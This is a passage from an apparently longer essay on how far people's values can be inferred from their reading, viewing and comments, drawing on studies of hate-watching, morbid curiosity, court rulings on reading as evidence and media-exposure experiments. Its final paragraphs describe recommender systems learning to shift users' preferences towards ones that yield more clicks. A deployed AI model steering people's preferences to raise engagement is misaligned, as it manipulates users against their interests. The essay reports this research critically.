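Excluding the unsure cases, a program that treated every reply as support would be wrong about three-quarters of the replies to Democratic posts and right about two-thirds of the replies to Republican ones, because Republicans wrote most of the replies to both parties' posts in this collection. Treating every reply as opposition would reverse these results.

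In *Cross-Partisan Discussions on YouTube*, Wu and Resnick (2021) analysed 134 million comments posted on American political videos in 2020 and estimated that conservatives wrote 26.3% of those on left-leaning videos. Liberals therefore wrote most of the comments on these videos, and it would usually have been right to assume that a commenter agreed with the channel's politics.

That doesn't show that a liberal viewer was more likely to comment than a conservative one. If conservatives made up only 10% of viewers, the average conservative viewer commented more than three times as often as the average liberal one. To know which way a comment should change our estimate, we need to know who watched as well as who commented.

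The kind of engagement also matters. Donati and Song worked with the campaign group Color of Change to advertise posts about racial justice to about 135,000 Facebook users. In strongly Democratic areas, 0.8% of the people reached commented, compared with 1.3% in strongly Republican areas. One-click reactions, such as "like" or "angry", were more common in the strongly Democratic areas, at about 10% compared with 7.5%. Most comments leaned conservative, even in Democratic areas, while most reactions everywhere were "like", "love" or "care".

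A program that treated both comments and reactions as approval would combine two opposing signals. Donati and Song had data about areas rather than individuals, so we can't tell from their figures how much more often a conservative commented than a liberal in the same area. Facebook also chose to show the posts to people it expected to respond.

In a second campaign, Donati and Song showed posts to about a million other users and varied the comments underneath. Opposing comments increased later comments, reactions and shares by about 43% compared with posts that had none. But in a separate survey experiment, similar comments reduced donations to Color of Change by 7.2%. A charity that measured success by engagement could believe it was gaining support while losing donations.

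### Anti-fans

Research on television audiences helps explain why people spend time on things they dislike. The media scholar Jonathan Gray introduced the term "anti-fans" in 2003 for people who dislike a programme or other work. In *How Do I Dislike Thee?*, Gray (2019) recalls worrying that researchers had concentrated on fans and neglected anti-fans and casual viewers.

Many anti-fans leave no viewing record. In *On Anti-Fans and Paratexts*, an interview with Jenkins (2010), Gray points out that people can know they hate a programme after seeing only parts of it, or none. A viewing record therefore misses people who avoid a programme because they dislike it, and people who keep watching out of dislike may be counted as fans.

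For *Dislike-Minded* (Gray, 2021), a team interviewed more than 200 people about media they disliked. An article from the University of Wisconsin–Madison describes one of them, a Black woman in a small Midwestern town who disliked the reality series *Basketball Wives*. She lived among people who thought they knew Black culture from television, and she had hoped the programme would offer them something better. A gay interviewee disliked *Modern Family* because he thought it made its gay couple conform to heterosexual norms.

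Gray concluded that dislike often comes from disappointment rather than snobbery. One woman's objection to *Basketball Wives* reveals much more about her values than a record of whether she watched the show would, but Gray's team learned of the objection by asking her.

People who keep watching programmes they dislike have various motives. *The Road to Moral Superiority Was Paved with Hate-Watching*, a study led by T. Phillip Madison, defines hate-watching as repeatedly watching things we hate to get some gratification from them. The researchers interviewed 23 college students. Some enjoyed feeling morally superior or having their beliefs confirmed, some wanted to understand "the other side", and some used the programmes to bond with friends.

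Tomos (2026) reports in *Wired* that the students mostly hate-watched reality television or political and news figures. Several described an adrenaline rush, and some came to feel a hostile but real connection to people on screen whom they would never meet. Interviews with 23 students can show that these motives exist, but not how common they are.

Hate-reading and monitoring opponents can overlap. Someone who starts watching a politician's speeches to understand the other side may come to enjoy despising the politician, with no change in the viewing record.

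### How common is it?

There are few good estimates of how many people watch programmes they dislike. *Only 11% of Americans Finish What They Watch* (2025), a survey of 1,000 Americans by the home cinema furniture seller Octane Seating, found that 38% sometimes watched programmes they didn't like to be part of the conversation, and 12% did so regularly. Tomos cites what appears to be the same survey in an article about hate-watching, but someone who watches a programme to talk about it over lunch at work needn't feel hostile towards it.

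USC Annenberg's *Liberals and conservatives have wildly different TV-viewing habits* describes a survey of more than 3,000 Americans about 50 programmes. Liberal, conservative and mixed groups all watched *Pawn Stars*, a reality series set in a pawnshop, yet it was one of the least-liked programmes. The researchers concluded that it was the most hate-watched show in America.

A programme's large audience and poor ratings indicate hate-watching only if the same people watched and disliked it. If 30% of people watch a programme and love it, and the other 70% dislike it and never watch, it will have a large audience and poor ratings even though nobody is hate-watching. To estimate how common hate-watching is, researchers would need to ask people whether they disliked particular programmes they had recently watched, and whether that was why they watched.

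### What outrage reveals

Hostile reading may still show what a person cares about. People rarely get outraged about things that don't matter to them. Mochon and Schwartz's experiment supports this, since disagreement provoked comments about vaccines but not about phones. If a man writes forty angry comments about the hotel and none about the new bypass, he probably cares more about the hotel.

This is a strong reply, but it shows which subjects matter to someone more clearly than which values do. A man who is angry about the plan may be worried about crime, or he may think it disgraceful to put refugee families in a hotel with no kitchens. In Schwartz's terms, the first concern is closer to security and the second to universalism. Outrage can also be partly a pastime, as it was for the students who enjoyed the adrenaline.

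The text of a comment can often reveal the commenter's politics. Singh and colleagues used a language model to label the political side of people replying to posts on X, based on the original post, the reply and the replier's short biography. Measured against human coders' labels for 384 replies, the model's F1 scores were 0.89 for Democrats, 0.93 for Republicans and 0.62 for people whose side was unclear. The biography may explain some of the model's success, since people often state their politics there.

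Rudeness alone would be a much poorer guide, because people are often rude to their own side and can be polite to the other. Singh and colleagues found that people's replies to the other party were only slightly more toxic than replies to their own. From the effect sizes they report, a randomly chosen reply to the other party would be more toxic than a randomly chosen reply to the replier's own party only about 58 to 60% of the time.

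Mochon and Schwartz found that people were reluctant to follow authors they disagreed with, so follows can also help show which side a person is on. Suppose supporters of the hotel are ten times as likely as opponents to follow the charity that posted about it. For someone who comments on the post and follows the charity, the likelihood ratios are 1/4 for the comment and 10 for the follow. If the two actions are independent among supporters and among opponents, the probability that the person supports the hotel rises from 50% to 71%, whereas the comment alone would have lowered it to 20%.

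Following a writer doesn't prove that someone supports them. A campaigner who reads a hostile column every Thursday might well follow its author to avoid missing anything. A program that has people's comments should read them before relying on who follows whom.

### What a page view leaves undecided

Most readers don't comment, so they usually leave no text to analyze. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, tested how much a click alone reveals. They built an imitation social media site and gave people in Britain and the United States two minutes to scroll through 100 or 120 political posts, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. The site showed only about the first 100 characters of each post, and people could click "Read more", like the post or share it.

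People's likes and shares followed their politics fairly closely, but their clicks on "Read more" barely did. For each standard deviation further right a person was, the odds of picking a right-leaning post over a left-leaning one rose by about 8% for clicks and nearly doubled for likes and shares.

Imagine two people who click equally often, one a standard deviation to the left of average and the other a standard deviation to the right. Suppose also that an average person is equally likely to open left-leaning and right-leaning posts. If one of the two likes a right-leaning post, there is about a 65% chance that it was the person on the right, compared with about 52% if one of them only opens it.

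The difference may be smaller on real platforms, where a familiar name or picture makes a post's politics more obvious and people may avoid opening posts from the other side. In one of the American studies, people clicked very slightly more on posts they disagreed with. Mochon and Schwartz found a much stronger tendency to do this with their Facebook advertisements, so whether a click should move our estimate of someone's values towards or away from those in the post may depend on the post and the platform.

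Ruth didn't comment on any of the eleven articles about the hotel, so the newspaper's log doesn't show whether she supported the plan, opposed it or had no view. The time she spent on each page wouldn't show this either, since angry people can also read to the end. If she had written even a sentence or two, a language model could probably have worked out which side she was on, though perhaps not why.

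## Reading out of curiosity

The newspaper's stories about the hotel often ended with something undecided, such as how the council would vote. Ruth may have opened the next one just to find out, without being on either side.

In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) describes curiosity as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap in their knowledge. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) explain that this gap is between what a person knows and what they want to know, and that the information that would close it is valuable to them in itself. Someone who hears that the police have found a body in the canal wants to know whose it is, without enjoying the subject or approving of murder.

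Loewenstein says that curiosity is intense but short-lived, that it is associated with impulsive behaviour, and that satisfying it tends to disappoint. People still hold their values after reflecting on them, but someone who stayed up until 2 a.m. to learn how a murder trial ended may feel by breakfast that it wasn't worth knowing.

Curiosity is only one reason people want information. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, distinguish it from needing facts to make a decision and from wanting to savour good news and ignore bad. These motives could produce different patterns in Ruth's record. If she wanted the hotel plan to succeed and liked to savour good news, she would read more after a vote in its favour than after a setback. If she were only curious, she would read most while the result was uncertain and lose interest once the council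 had decided either way. But supporters and opponents also want to know how a vote went, so eleven articles from one month probably couldn't show which motive she had.

### Choosing to look

People will even choose to see things that almost nobody likes. In *Choosing the negative* (Oosterwijk, 2017), students at the University of Amsterdam saw two small pictures for two seconds, chose which one they wanted to see, and then viewed it full-screen for four seconds. Some pictures showed violence or death among groups of people, such as a man being beaten in a subway. Others were close-ups of injuries and corpses, or of threatening animals and insects. The table gives the percentage of choices in which students picked the unpleasant picture.

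| Unpleasant picture | Study 1, against neutral | Study 2, against neutral | Study 2, against positive | Study 3, against neutral | Study 3, against positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence or death among people | 62% | 58% | 43% | 67% | 47% |
| Close-ups of injury or death | 43% | 36% | 35% | 35% | 32% |
| Animals and insects | 35% | 39% | 30% | not tested | not tested |

In the third study, students chose from written descriptions instead of small pictures, with similar results.

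Students chose close-ups of injuries about a third of the time, but probably not because they approved of injuries. Some of the neutral pictures in the first study showed plants and household items, so boredom may explain part of the result. Oosterwijk had also warned the students that the material could be shocking, and the most squeamish may have stayed away. The first study used the choices of only 50 people.

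Oosterwijk distinguishes wanting to see something from liking it, and cites an earlier study in which people found disturbing art both unpleasant and interesting. Viewing time is a poor measure of either, because people with a phobia find it hard to look away from the thing they fear. A program that treated long viewing as approval could label someone with a spider phobia as liking spiders.

In a later brain-imaging study, *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, Oosterwijk and colleagues argue that someone who chooses to look must have expected the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. They count learning something and reducing uncertainty among the benefits, and neither requires approval of the material.

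### A lasting taste for grim things

Curiosity about a particular question may pass quickly, but some people are persistently curious about danger. In *The psychology of morbid curiosity*, Scrivner (2021) defines this trait as a motivation to seek out information about dangerous phenomena and develops a 24-item questionnaire to measure it. The items cover the minds of dangerous people, violence between people, damage to the body, and paranormal threats such as ghosts. On a six-point scale, people were most interested in dangerous minds (3.83 on average) and least interested in damaged bodies (2.82). Scrivner suggests that people seek out such information because learning about threats helps them avoid harm.

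Questionnaire scores were stable over four to six weeks in a study of 317 people. In another study, 137 people completed the questionnaire and then chose between morbid and ordinary pictures and texts. Their scores explained 53% of the variation in their choices, a correlation of about 0.73. If scores and choices both follow bell curves, the questionnaire would place about 76% of people on the correct side of the median, compared with 59% when Kalimeri and colleagues predicted universalism from phone apps.

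This comparison makes the questionnaire look better than it should, because people answered questions about their interest in morbid things just before the task offered them some. Even so, a person's choice of grim material seems to be much better evidence of morbid curiosity than ordinary browsing is of values.

A longer record won't necessarily help to separate curiosity from values. If a woman reads about murders every week for ten years, her interest is clearly stable, but it may still be curiosity. PsyPost's *A trait called morbid curiosity might explain why some people are attracted* (2022) describes a survey of 146 students who were passionate about music, in which fans of violently themed music scored higher on Scrivner's scale. They may play such songs for years without favouring violence.

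Many people who aren't especially interested in murder also prefer dark entertainment. UC Davis' *To Combat Life's Stress, People Seek Negative Entertainment* describes three experiments with more than 500 people between 2020 and 2023. Most participants persistently preferred negative, highly arousing media, and putting them in a bad mood seemed to strengthen the preference. They were also more likely to choose the negative option when the alternatives differed widely, so the layout of a streaming service's menu could make its customers' viewing records look darker.

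The preference appeared among adults under 50, while older people tended to seek more escapist entertainment. A program that treated dark viewing as a sign of harsh values would therefore tend to judge younger people more severely. It could also misread why someone watched a particular film. One of the researchers, Richard Huskey, asks why anyone would watch *Schindler's List* if people use entertainment to cheer themselves up. Some may watch it because they think everyone ought to know about the Holocaust, which is closer to a value than to a taste for dark films.

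### Four readers

A crime novelist spends a month reading about poisons. Suppose that one person in 100,000 is planning a poisoning, that everyone planning one reads about poisons, and that 1% of other people do too. Reading about poisons then has a likelihood ratio of 100, but only about one reader in 1,000 is planning a poisoning. Buying a poison, or studying a particular person's medicines and routine, would be much more worrying. It would be reassuring if the novelist had drafted a chapter about a death from the same poison.

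Suppose a churchgoer borrows five books by atheists. She may be losing her faith, preparing to defend it, or trying to understand her son. If she reads a Christian reply after each one, she is probably still weighing the arguments, though she might also do this if she were losing her faith and hoping to recover it. If a year later she still goes to church every Sunday and gives it a tenth of her income, borrowing the books probably didn't mean she had rejected her faith. Her notes in the margins could show this sooner.

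A fifteen-year-old spends several weeks reading about bisexuality. He may be bisexual, wonder whether he is, or have a friend who has just come out. Even a correct guess about his sexuality wouldn't show what he considers important, because sexuality isn't a value. A personal reason would be more likely if he kept returning to the subject for months or typed questions about himself. But he may not yet know whether he is bisexual, and if he doesn't, his reading history can't show it. The best evidence is what he chooses to say about himself when he is ready. A program's guess before then could do him serious harm if his family saw it.

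A historian of fascism owns more fascist pamphlets than most fascists do. She also owns survivors' memoirs, police files and the work of other historians, which makes it less likely that she sympathizes with fascism. They don't rule it out, because a committed fascist may read opponents to answer them. The books she has written would show what she thinks of the pamphlets, and a donation to a fascist party would be strong evidence that she sympathizes.

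### Books as evidence in court

American judges have faced a similar problem when prosecutors offered a defendant's books as evidence. Under the federal rules, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case at all more or less probable, which means its likelihood ratio isn't 1. Prosecutors generally can't use a person's character to show that the person acted in keeping with it, but they can use the person's other acts to prove things like motive, intent or knowledge. Judges may still exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

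The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, applied these principles in *United States v. Giese* (1979). Frank Giese, a professor of French who had founded a radical bookshop in Portland, Oregon, had been convicted of conspiracy over the bombing of military recruiting centres. The prosecution introduced *From the Movement Toward Revolution*, a book that bore the fingerprints of Giese and three other conspirators. The fingerprints supported testimony that they knew one another, and the book's contents were irrelevant for that purpose.

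Giese then showed the jury 18 other books, including his own work on French lyric poetry, as examples of what he sold, owned or read. In response, the prosecutor had him read aloud a passage from *From the Movement Toward Revolution* that described revolution as violence, war and bloodshed.

Two of the three judges upheld the conviction. Judge Trask held that Giese had used his books to suggest that he was peaceful, so the prosecution could use another book to answer him. Trask stressed that this was not a general rule allowing the government to use people's reading habits against them. He contrasted the case with that of a man named McCrea, who was charged with possessing unregistered firearms and explosive devices. Owning books about bombs may suggest that someone knows how to use bombs, but not that they have any.

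Judge Hufstedler dissented, arguing that nobody can infer a person's character from the books they read. Hufstedler added that the fingerprints could have dated from any time since the book came out in 1971, so they didn't show that the people who left them had ever met. The book had entered the trial as a physical object, but in closing the prosecutor used it as evidence of what Giese wanted to do, quoting from the pages with his fingerprints and calling the book a guide to urban warfare.

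*Guam v. Shymanovitz* (1998) concerned a school counsellor accused of sexually abusing boys. To prove intent, the prosecution used a police officer's description of gay pornographic magazines from the counsellor's home and the text of two stories in them. The court reversed the convictions in an opinion by Judge Reinhardt. Reinhardt wrote that owning material that describes an act makes it "neither more nor less likely" that the owner would intentionally do it. At most, the magazines showed an interest in looking at or reading such things. By the prosecution's reasoning, a collection of Agatha Christie novels would count against a murder suspect. Reinhardt also thought the jury might have inferred that the defendant was gay and therefore, out of prejudice, that he was likely to abuse children.

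The court changed its position in *United States v. Curtin* (2007). Kevin Curtin had travelled to Las Vegas to meet a detective who had posed online as a 14-year-old girl. He said he had expected an adult playing a role. The police found more than 140 stories about adults having sex with children on his handheld computer. The trial judge admitted five and told the jury to treat them as evidence on specific points such as intent, not of Curtin's general tendencies.

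Fifteen judges reheard Curtin's appeal. Judge Trott, writing for eight of them, rejected the idea that lawful reading matter could never count as evidence of this kind. The stories were relevant because the only real dispute was whether Curtin had intended to meet a child or an adult. Trott noted that if the stories had been about adults playing roles, Curtin would have wanted the jury to know about them. But he limited the decision to the facts of the case. A book about a train robbery might be relevant in a train robbery case, but would not necessarily be relevant to an ordinary theft.

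All fifteen judges agreed to reverse the conviction because the trial judge had admitted the five stories without reading all of them in full. When Curtin appealed again after the case returned to the trial court, the Ninth Circuit (2009) treated *Shymanovitz* as overruled.

A law review article, *Possession of Reading Material and Intent to Commit a Crime*, points out that the 2007 decision allows possession to count as evidence of intent even without proof that the owner read the material. Judge Kleinfeld, joined by four colleagues, had objected to this. Curtin said he had downloaded 147 stories in a single file, and if the five admitted into evidence were of typical length, the collection ran to nearly 3,000 pages. Kleinfeld also argued that people often fantasise about things they firmly intend never to do. But he accepted that an instruction manual and a train timetable might be relevant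 against someone accused of planting a sophisticated bomb on a train.

### Knowledge, intent and character

Reinhardt's claim implies that the likelihood ratio for reading matter is 1, while Trott's implies that it can be higher. Neither gave figures, and Trott relied on what "our human experiences tell us". Trott's view seems more plausible in Curtin's case, where the stories bore directly on a narrow question. Kleinfeld is probably right that most people with criminal fantasies never act on them. The probability of a crime may therefore remain low even after we take the reading into account, but the ratio can still be higher than 1.

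These cases suggest that reading can be good evidence of what a person knows, because people learn from what they read. It can also help establish a specific intent when other evidence has already shown what the person did and only the intent is in question. It is much weaker evidence of character, and a value is closer to character than to knowledge or intent. A program that infers Ruth's values from her reading is also not answering a narrow question about something she did.

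Trask quotes a 1948 Supreme Court opinion, which explains that courts exclude character evidence because juries tend to give it too much weight, not because character is irrelevant. In principle, a program could avoid this mistake by giving each book its proper likelihood ratio. But people who read the program's profile may still give it too much weight, as jurors do with character evidence.

What people say about their reading is usually better evidence than the reading itself. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reading Material as Evidence, and the First Amendment*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh notes that the Supreme Court already allows prosecutors to use a person's words as evidence of motive or intent. It is less clear when they may use what the person read. Kleinfeld discusses an earlier case in which a man was convicted of a racially motivated attack that followed a conversation with friends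 about the film *Mississippi Burning*. Kleinfeld thinks the conversation proved the man's motive, not the fact that he had seen the film. A program with only his viewing record might have concluded that he cared about civil rights.

### What curiosity can reveal

We may still be able to infer something about a person's values from their curiosity, because people are more curious about some subjects than others. According to Golman and colleagues, people become curious about questions that capture their attention, and they also look for information on subjects they like thinking about. Someone who spends six weeks reading about care homes, for example, may well be worried about a parent.

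This argument is strongest when people had the question before they started reading. A headline can make almost anyone curious by withholding the end of a story, so clicking on it is weak evidence of what they cared about beforehand. Even when the question was their own, their concern is clearer than the value behind it, as with outrage. People may read about care homes to make their mother happy or to protect their inheritance.

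Scrivner found that morbidly curious people tended to be more rebellious and more curious about other people. PsyPost's *Unsettling events and alternative tales* describes research in which they were also more likely to believe in conspiracy theories in general. These are differences between groups, though, and many people enjoy a documentary about a conspiracy without believing it.

A more promising idea is to treat the breadth of someone's reading as evidence of openness. Schwartz's values include self-direction (thinking for oneself and exploring) and stimulation (seeking novelty). If the churchgoer reads both atheists and theologians, a program could raise its estimate of how much she values self-direction without deciding which side convinced her.

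But a varied record may also come from a shared account, a job on a newspaper's culture desk or a feed designed to show a mix of topics. And wide reading doesn't show that someone treats openness as a standard for judging what people should do. A curious person may read widely and still want the library to ban many books. If Ruth spoke up to keep a book she disliked on the library's shelves, that would be better evidence that she values openness than a long list of unusual loans.

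## Whether people believe what they read

A churchgoer who borrows five books by atheists may keep her faith, or one of the books may change her mind, and her library record would look the same either way. People who read a lot on one side of a question do tend to be on that side. This may be because they choose material they already agree with, which researchers call selection, or because the material persuades them, which is called influence.

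Suppose 1,000 people live in Ruth's town and 250 of them read a newsletter that favours the hotel plan. Of these readers, 200 support the plan, as do 300 of the other 750 people. Selection alone could produce these figures if 500 people supported the plan from the start, and 40% of supporters but only 10% of opponents subscribed. Influence could also produce them if only 400 people supported the plan at first, a charity posted the newsletter to 250 people at random, and it persuaded 100 of the 150 opponents who received it.

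A reader has an 80% chance of supporting the plan whether selection or influence explains the figures, so a program that only has to guess people's present opinions can ignore the difference. The difference matters for inferring their earlier or later opinions. If selection explains the figures, reading the newsletter is evidence of what someone thought beforehand, and they would probably think the same if it closed. If influence does, reading it is no guide to their earlier views, and the new opinion may fade without it.

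### Choosing what one agrees with

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 91 studies of how people select information, with nearly 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people gave an opinion and then chose what to read from a list of titles, half of which supported it. In one 1961 study, mothers said whether they thought children's development depended mainly on genes or upbringing, then chose between speeches defending each view. Most chose the speech they already agreed with.

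On average, people preferred material they agreed with by 0.36 standard deviations, which Hart and colleagues convert to odds of 1.92 to 1. At those odds, someone choosing between one article on each side would pick the one they agreed with about 66% of the time. Albarracín described the same result to the Illinois News Bureau by saying that people are willing to seek out the other side about one time in three.

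If supporters and opponents of the hotel plan prefer their own side equally strongly, 1.92 is also the likelihood ratio for one such choice. If Ruth picked the favourable article, the probability that she supports the plan would then rise from 50% to 66%.

The preference was stronger on questions that the researchers judged to involve lasting values, such as abortion and euthanasia (0.51 standard deviations, against 0.24 on other questions). By the same conversion, people would pick the agreeable article 72% of the time on these questions and 61% on the others. If Ruth picked the favourable article in four of five choices on one such question, the probability that she supports the plan would rise from 50% to 94%. This assumes that her choices were independent given her side, which is rarely true of real choices. Most records also omit the articles a person turned down. A record of choices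 between two sides could still be good evidence.

The preference also varied between people, from 0.69 among closed-minded participants to 0.11 among open-minded ones, though each figure comes from just six groups. An open-minded reader would pick the article they agree with about 55% of the time, so a program would learn least about these readers' opinions.

When the opposing material was more useful, for example because participants expected to debate the subject, the preference reversed (−0.39), and they would pick the opposing article about two-thirds of the time.

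About 84% of the groups in the analysis were university students, 86% of the research took place in laboratories, and half of the results date from 1981 or earlier. Everyday reading may match people's opinions more closely than these results suggest, and choice may be only part of the reason. Hart and colleagues discuss a 1965 review which concluded that people mostly encounter agreeable information in daily life because more of it surrounds them. For example, someone whose whole family reads the same newspaper may share its politics without ever comparing it with another.

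### Resentment and extremist channels

The strongest evidence that a media record can track attitudes comes from YouTube. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020 for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. They used lists from academics, journalists and campaign groups to identify 290 extremist channels, many of them white supremacist, and 322 "alternative" channels, which try to make discredited views respectable.

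Chen and colleagues had answers from 851 of the participants to a late 2018 survey. The survey measured racial resentment and hostile sexism, for instance with a question about whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. The researchers then estimated how much time people with different scores spent on these channels, allowing for age, sex, race and education.

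People with the lowest score for hostile sexism would spend an estimated 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels and 0.08 minutes on extremist ones. For those with the highest score, the estimates were 383 and 51 minutes. Hostile sexism didn't predict time spent on mainstream news channels.

This relationship is far stronger than the one the German researchers found between browsing and attitudes to immigration, probably in part because many of these channels exist to promote a point of view. The viewers had also chosen the channels deliberately, since about 93% of views of alternative channels and 85% of views of extremist channels came from people who subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind.

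About 15% of participants saw at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% saw at least one from an extremist channel. Half of these viewers averaged about a minute a week or less, and some were probably just curious.

About 20 people, 1.7% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels. The estimate of 383 minutes therefore depends on a few heavy viewers, and another sample could give a rather different figure.

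It was also hard to tell from the viewing record which hostile attitude a person held. Racial resentment predicted viewing when Chen and colleagues left hostile sexism out of the analysis, but not when they included both. The two scores correlated at 0.84, so most people who scored high on one scored high on the other. Feelings towards Jews didn't predict viewing at all, although such channels often target Jews.

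As with the donations to the refugee charity, we can infer a lot from a strong relationship like this about the few people who watch such channels, but almost nothing about everyone else, because most people who are hostile to women probably never watch them.

People answered the survey in 2018, so the videos they watched in 2020 can't have caused their answers. But Chen and colleagues don't claim that resentment caused the viewing. Before YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, it may have introduced some people to these channels and made them more resentful.

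This seems to have been rare during the study itself, when only 3% of participants followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel without already subscribing to one of that kind. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023) also found little escalation. On a scale from −1 (very left-wing) to 1 (very right-wing), the videos recommended to a set of automated right-wing accounts moved only from 0.77 to 0.79 as the accounts followed one recommendation after another.

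Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, examined seven studies of whether YouTube's recommendations lead people towards extremist content, and six concluded that they do. Selection still better explains the viewing in 2020, especially because about half of all views of alternative and extremist channels came through links from outside YouTube, but it may not explain how the viewers first became resentful.

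Hostile sexism and racial resentment are attitudes towards groups, which are narrower than values. Someone who scores high on both probably cares less than most people about equal treatment, but may care just as much about family, tradition or personal freedom.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

To measure influence, researchers have to remove selection, which they can do by deciding at random who watches what. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, did this with American television. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative channel, and very little of its more liberal rivals. They recruited 763 people who were willing to change channels for money, and offered a random 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings between 31 August and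 25 September 2020.

The researchers told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they paid only people who passed quizzes about the programmes. Participants answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that the paid group watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week. Before the experiment, participants had watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week.

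A month of different news could change several things about a viewer:

- A factual belief concerns what is true, such as how many people the hotel would house.
- An opinion is a judgement on a particular question, such as whether the council should approve the plan.
- A feeling towards a person or group may be warm or hostile, such as sympathy for asylum seekers.
- A value applies across many questions, such as concern for people's welfare wherever they come from.

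The following table combines results from Picot, Lempinen, Yale Alumni Magazine and Columbia Journalism Review.

| Kind of change | Subject | Paid group compared with unpaid group |
|---|---|---|
| Factual belief | Other countries had controlled the pandemic better | 6 points more likely to believe it |
| Factual belief | Joe Biden would end police funding | 6 points less likely to believe it |
| Opinion | Voting by mail | 7 points more likely to support it |
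| Opinion | Race, climate change and policing | Largely unchanged |
| Feeling | Donald Trump | 3 points cooler on a "feeling thermometer" |
| Trust | Fox News would discuss something bad that Trump did | 0.20 SD more likely to disagree |
| Political allegiance | Party identification | No change |
| Political allegiance | Vote in the 2020 presidential election | No effect |

Watching CNN affected these viewers' beliefs and opinions even though they were firmly conservative and most distrusted the network. They learned from it without coming to like it any more.

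Most of the changes didn't last. The researchers surveyed participants three days after the payments stopped and again about two months later. By the second survey, according to Lempinen, the Fox News viewers had almost completely returned to their old viewing habits and political opinions. Kalla was more cautious. He told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive but that many effects appeared to have gone. The presidential election took place between the two surveys and may have overwhelmed any remaining effects.

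Broockman and Kalla explain the changes mainly by what each channel left out. The fact-checking website Truth or Fiction quotes their count of the words each channel devoted to Trump's failure to protect Americans from COVID-19: 21,244 on CNN and 2,086 on Fox News. A viewer who values security may underestimate a virus they have heard little about, then support stricter precautions after learning more. The new information has changed their opinion but not the value behind it. A program that inferred values directly from opinions would wrongly infer a change in values.

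Lempinen's article says that the switch changed viewers' opinions "but not their values". Its evidence is that attitudes to policing, climate change and race stayed much the same. But these attitudes are opinions too, and the researchers mention measuring knowledge, political attitudes and views of Trump, but not values. Attitudes to race and policing may have stayed much the same because CNN spent less time than Fox News on race and protests that month. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether watching CNN affected anyone's values, although a large effect in four weeks seems unlikely.

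Broockman and Kalla warn that the results may not apply to people who would refuse such an offer. Some participants may also have recorded Fox News and watched it later. *Persuading the Enemy* describes a design that addresses the first problem. Researchers note which channel people would prefer, then let some of them choose and assign the others at random. They can then see whether a programme affects its usual audience differently from people who would normally avoid it.

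The paid viewers' records would have misled anyone who used them to infer values. The records showed a sudden switch to CNN in September 2020, but the viewers had been chosen for payment at random. Within this group, switching to CNN that month was therefore almost no evidence of any value a person held in August (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

### Longer experiments and other media

In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. The offers substantially changed which news sites people visited. Reading news from the other side made people less negative about the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that an outlet's politics affected readers' political opinions.

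This result may differ from the CNN experiment's because the Fox News viewers got nearly six hours a week of the other side's news, while the Facebook users got extra posts in a feed. Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets, even outlets they subscribed to. A person's record may therefore contain little opposing news partly because Facebook left it out.

*The consequences of online partisan media* describes an experiment during the 2018 American elections that made people more likely to come across either the left-leaning HuffPost or the right-leaning Fox News online. Their reading habits changed for at least eight weeks, and they briefly knew more about recent events. There was little evidence of a direct effect on their opinions or feelings. But both groups trusted the mainstream media less up to a year later, so media can have a lasting influence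 on people without changing their opinions on particular issues.

Newer experiments also suggest that the effects depend on what people see and for how long. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports that brief exposure to slanted recommendations on YouTube had little effect. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) had people in Türkiye follow online news from across the political divide for seven months, and found evidence that their political views became more moderate (*Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*). Seven weeks of the algorithmic feed on X changed people's political priorities but not their party allegiance.

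If influence alone explained the views of the newsletter's readers in Ruth's town, the newsletter would have had to persuade two-thirds of the opponents. None of these experiments came close to that. So when a person's record closely matches their opinions, selection is probably the main reason, at least over weeks or months. Some of the attitudes people select by are also very stable. In the YouTube study, racial resentment scores from 2018 and 2020 had a correlation of 0.92.

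The experiments can't show how reading the same newspaper for forty years would affect someone, and their reported results concern knowledge, opinions, feelings, trust and political priorities, not values. To find out whether media change values, researchers could give people Schwartz's questionnaire before a long experiment of this kind and again a year after it ended.

### When the system also chooses the news

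A value model that only uses Ruth's records may be wrong about her values, but it doesn't change her. If the same system also chooses what she sees, it can change the evidence it learns from, and perhaps Ruth as well.

Suppose a news app guesses that Ruth is afraid of the hotel. Every day it shows her eight stories about crime near asylum accommodation and two about refugee families. Ruth opens half of each kind, so she reads four crime stories and one about a family. If the app doesn't account for how many of each it showed her, her choices will seem to confirm its guess, although she was equally likely to open either kind. After a month she has read about 120 crime stories and 30 about families. Like the Fox News viewers, she has learned mostly one side's facts, and she may now be more afraid than she was.

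Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that some recommenders have an incentive to change people's preferences. Some preferences are easier to satisfy, because more content matches them or because people who hold them strongly click more often. A program that maximises engagement over a long period can score higher by moving people towards these preferences. No engineer has to intend this, since the program only has to learn that showing certain items now leads to more clicks later.

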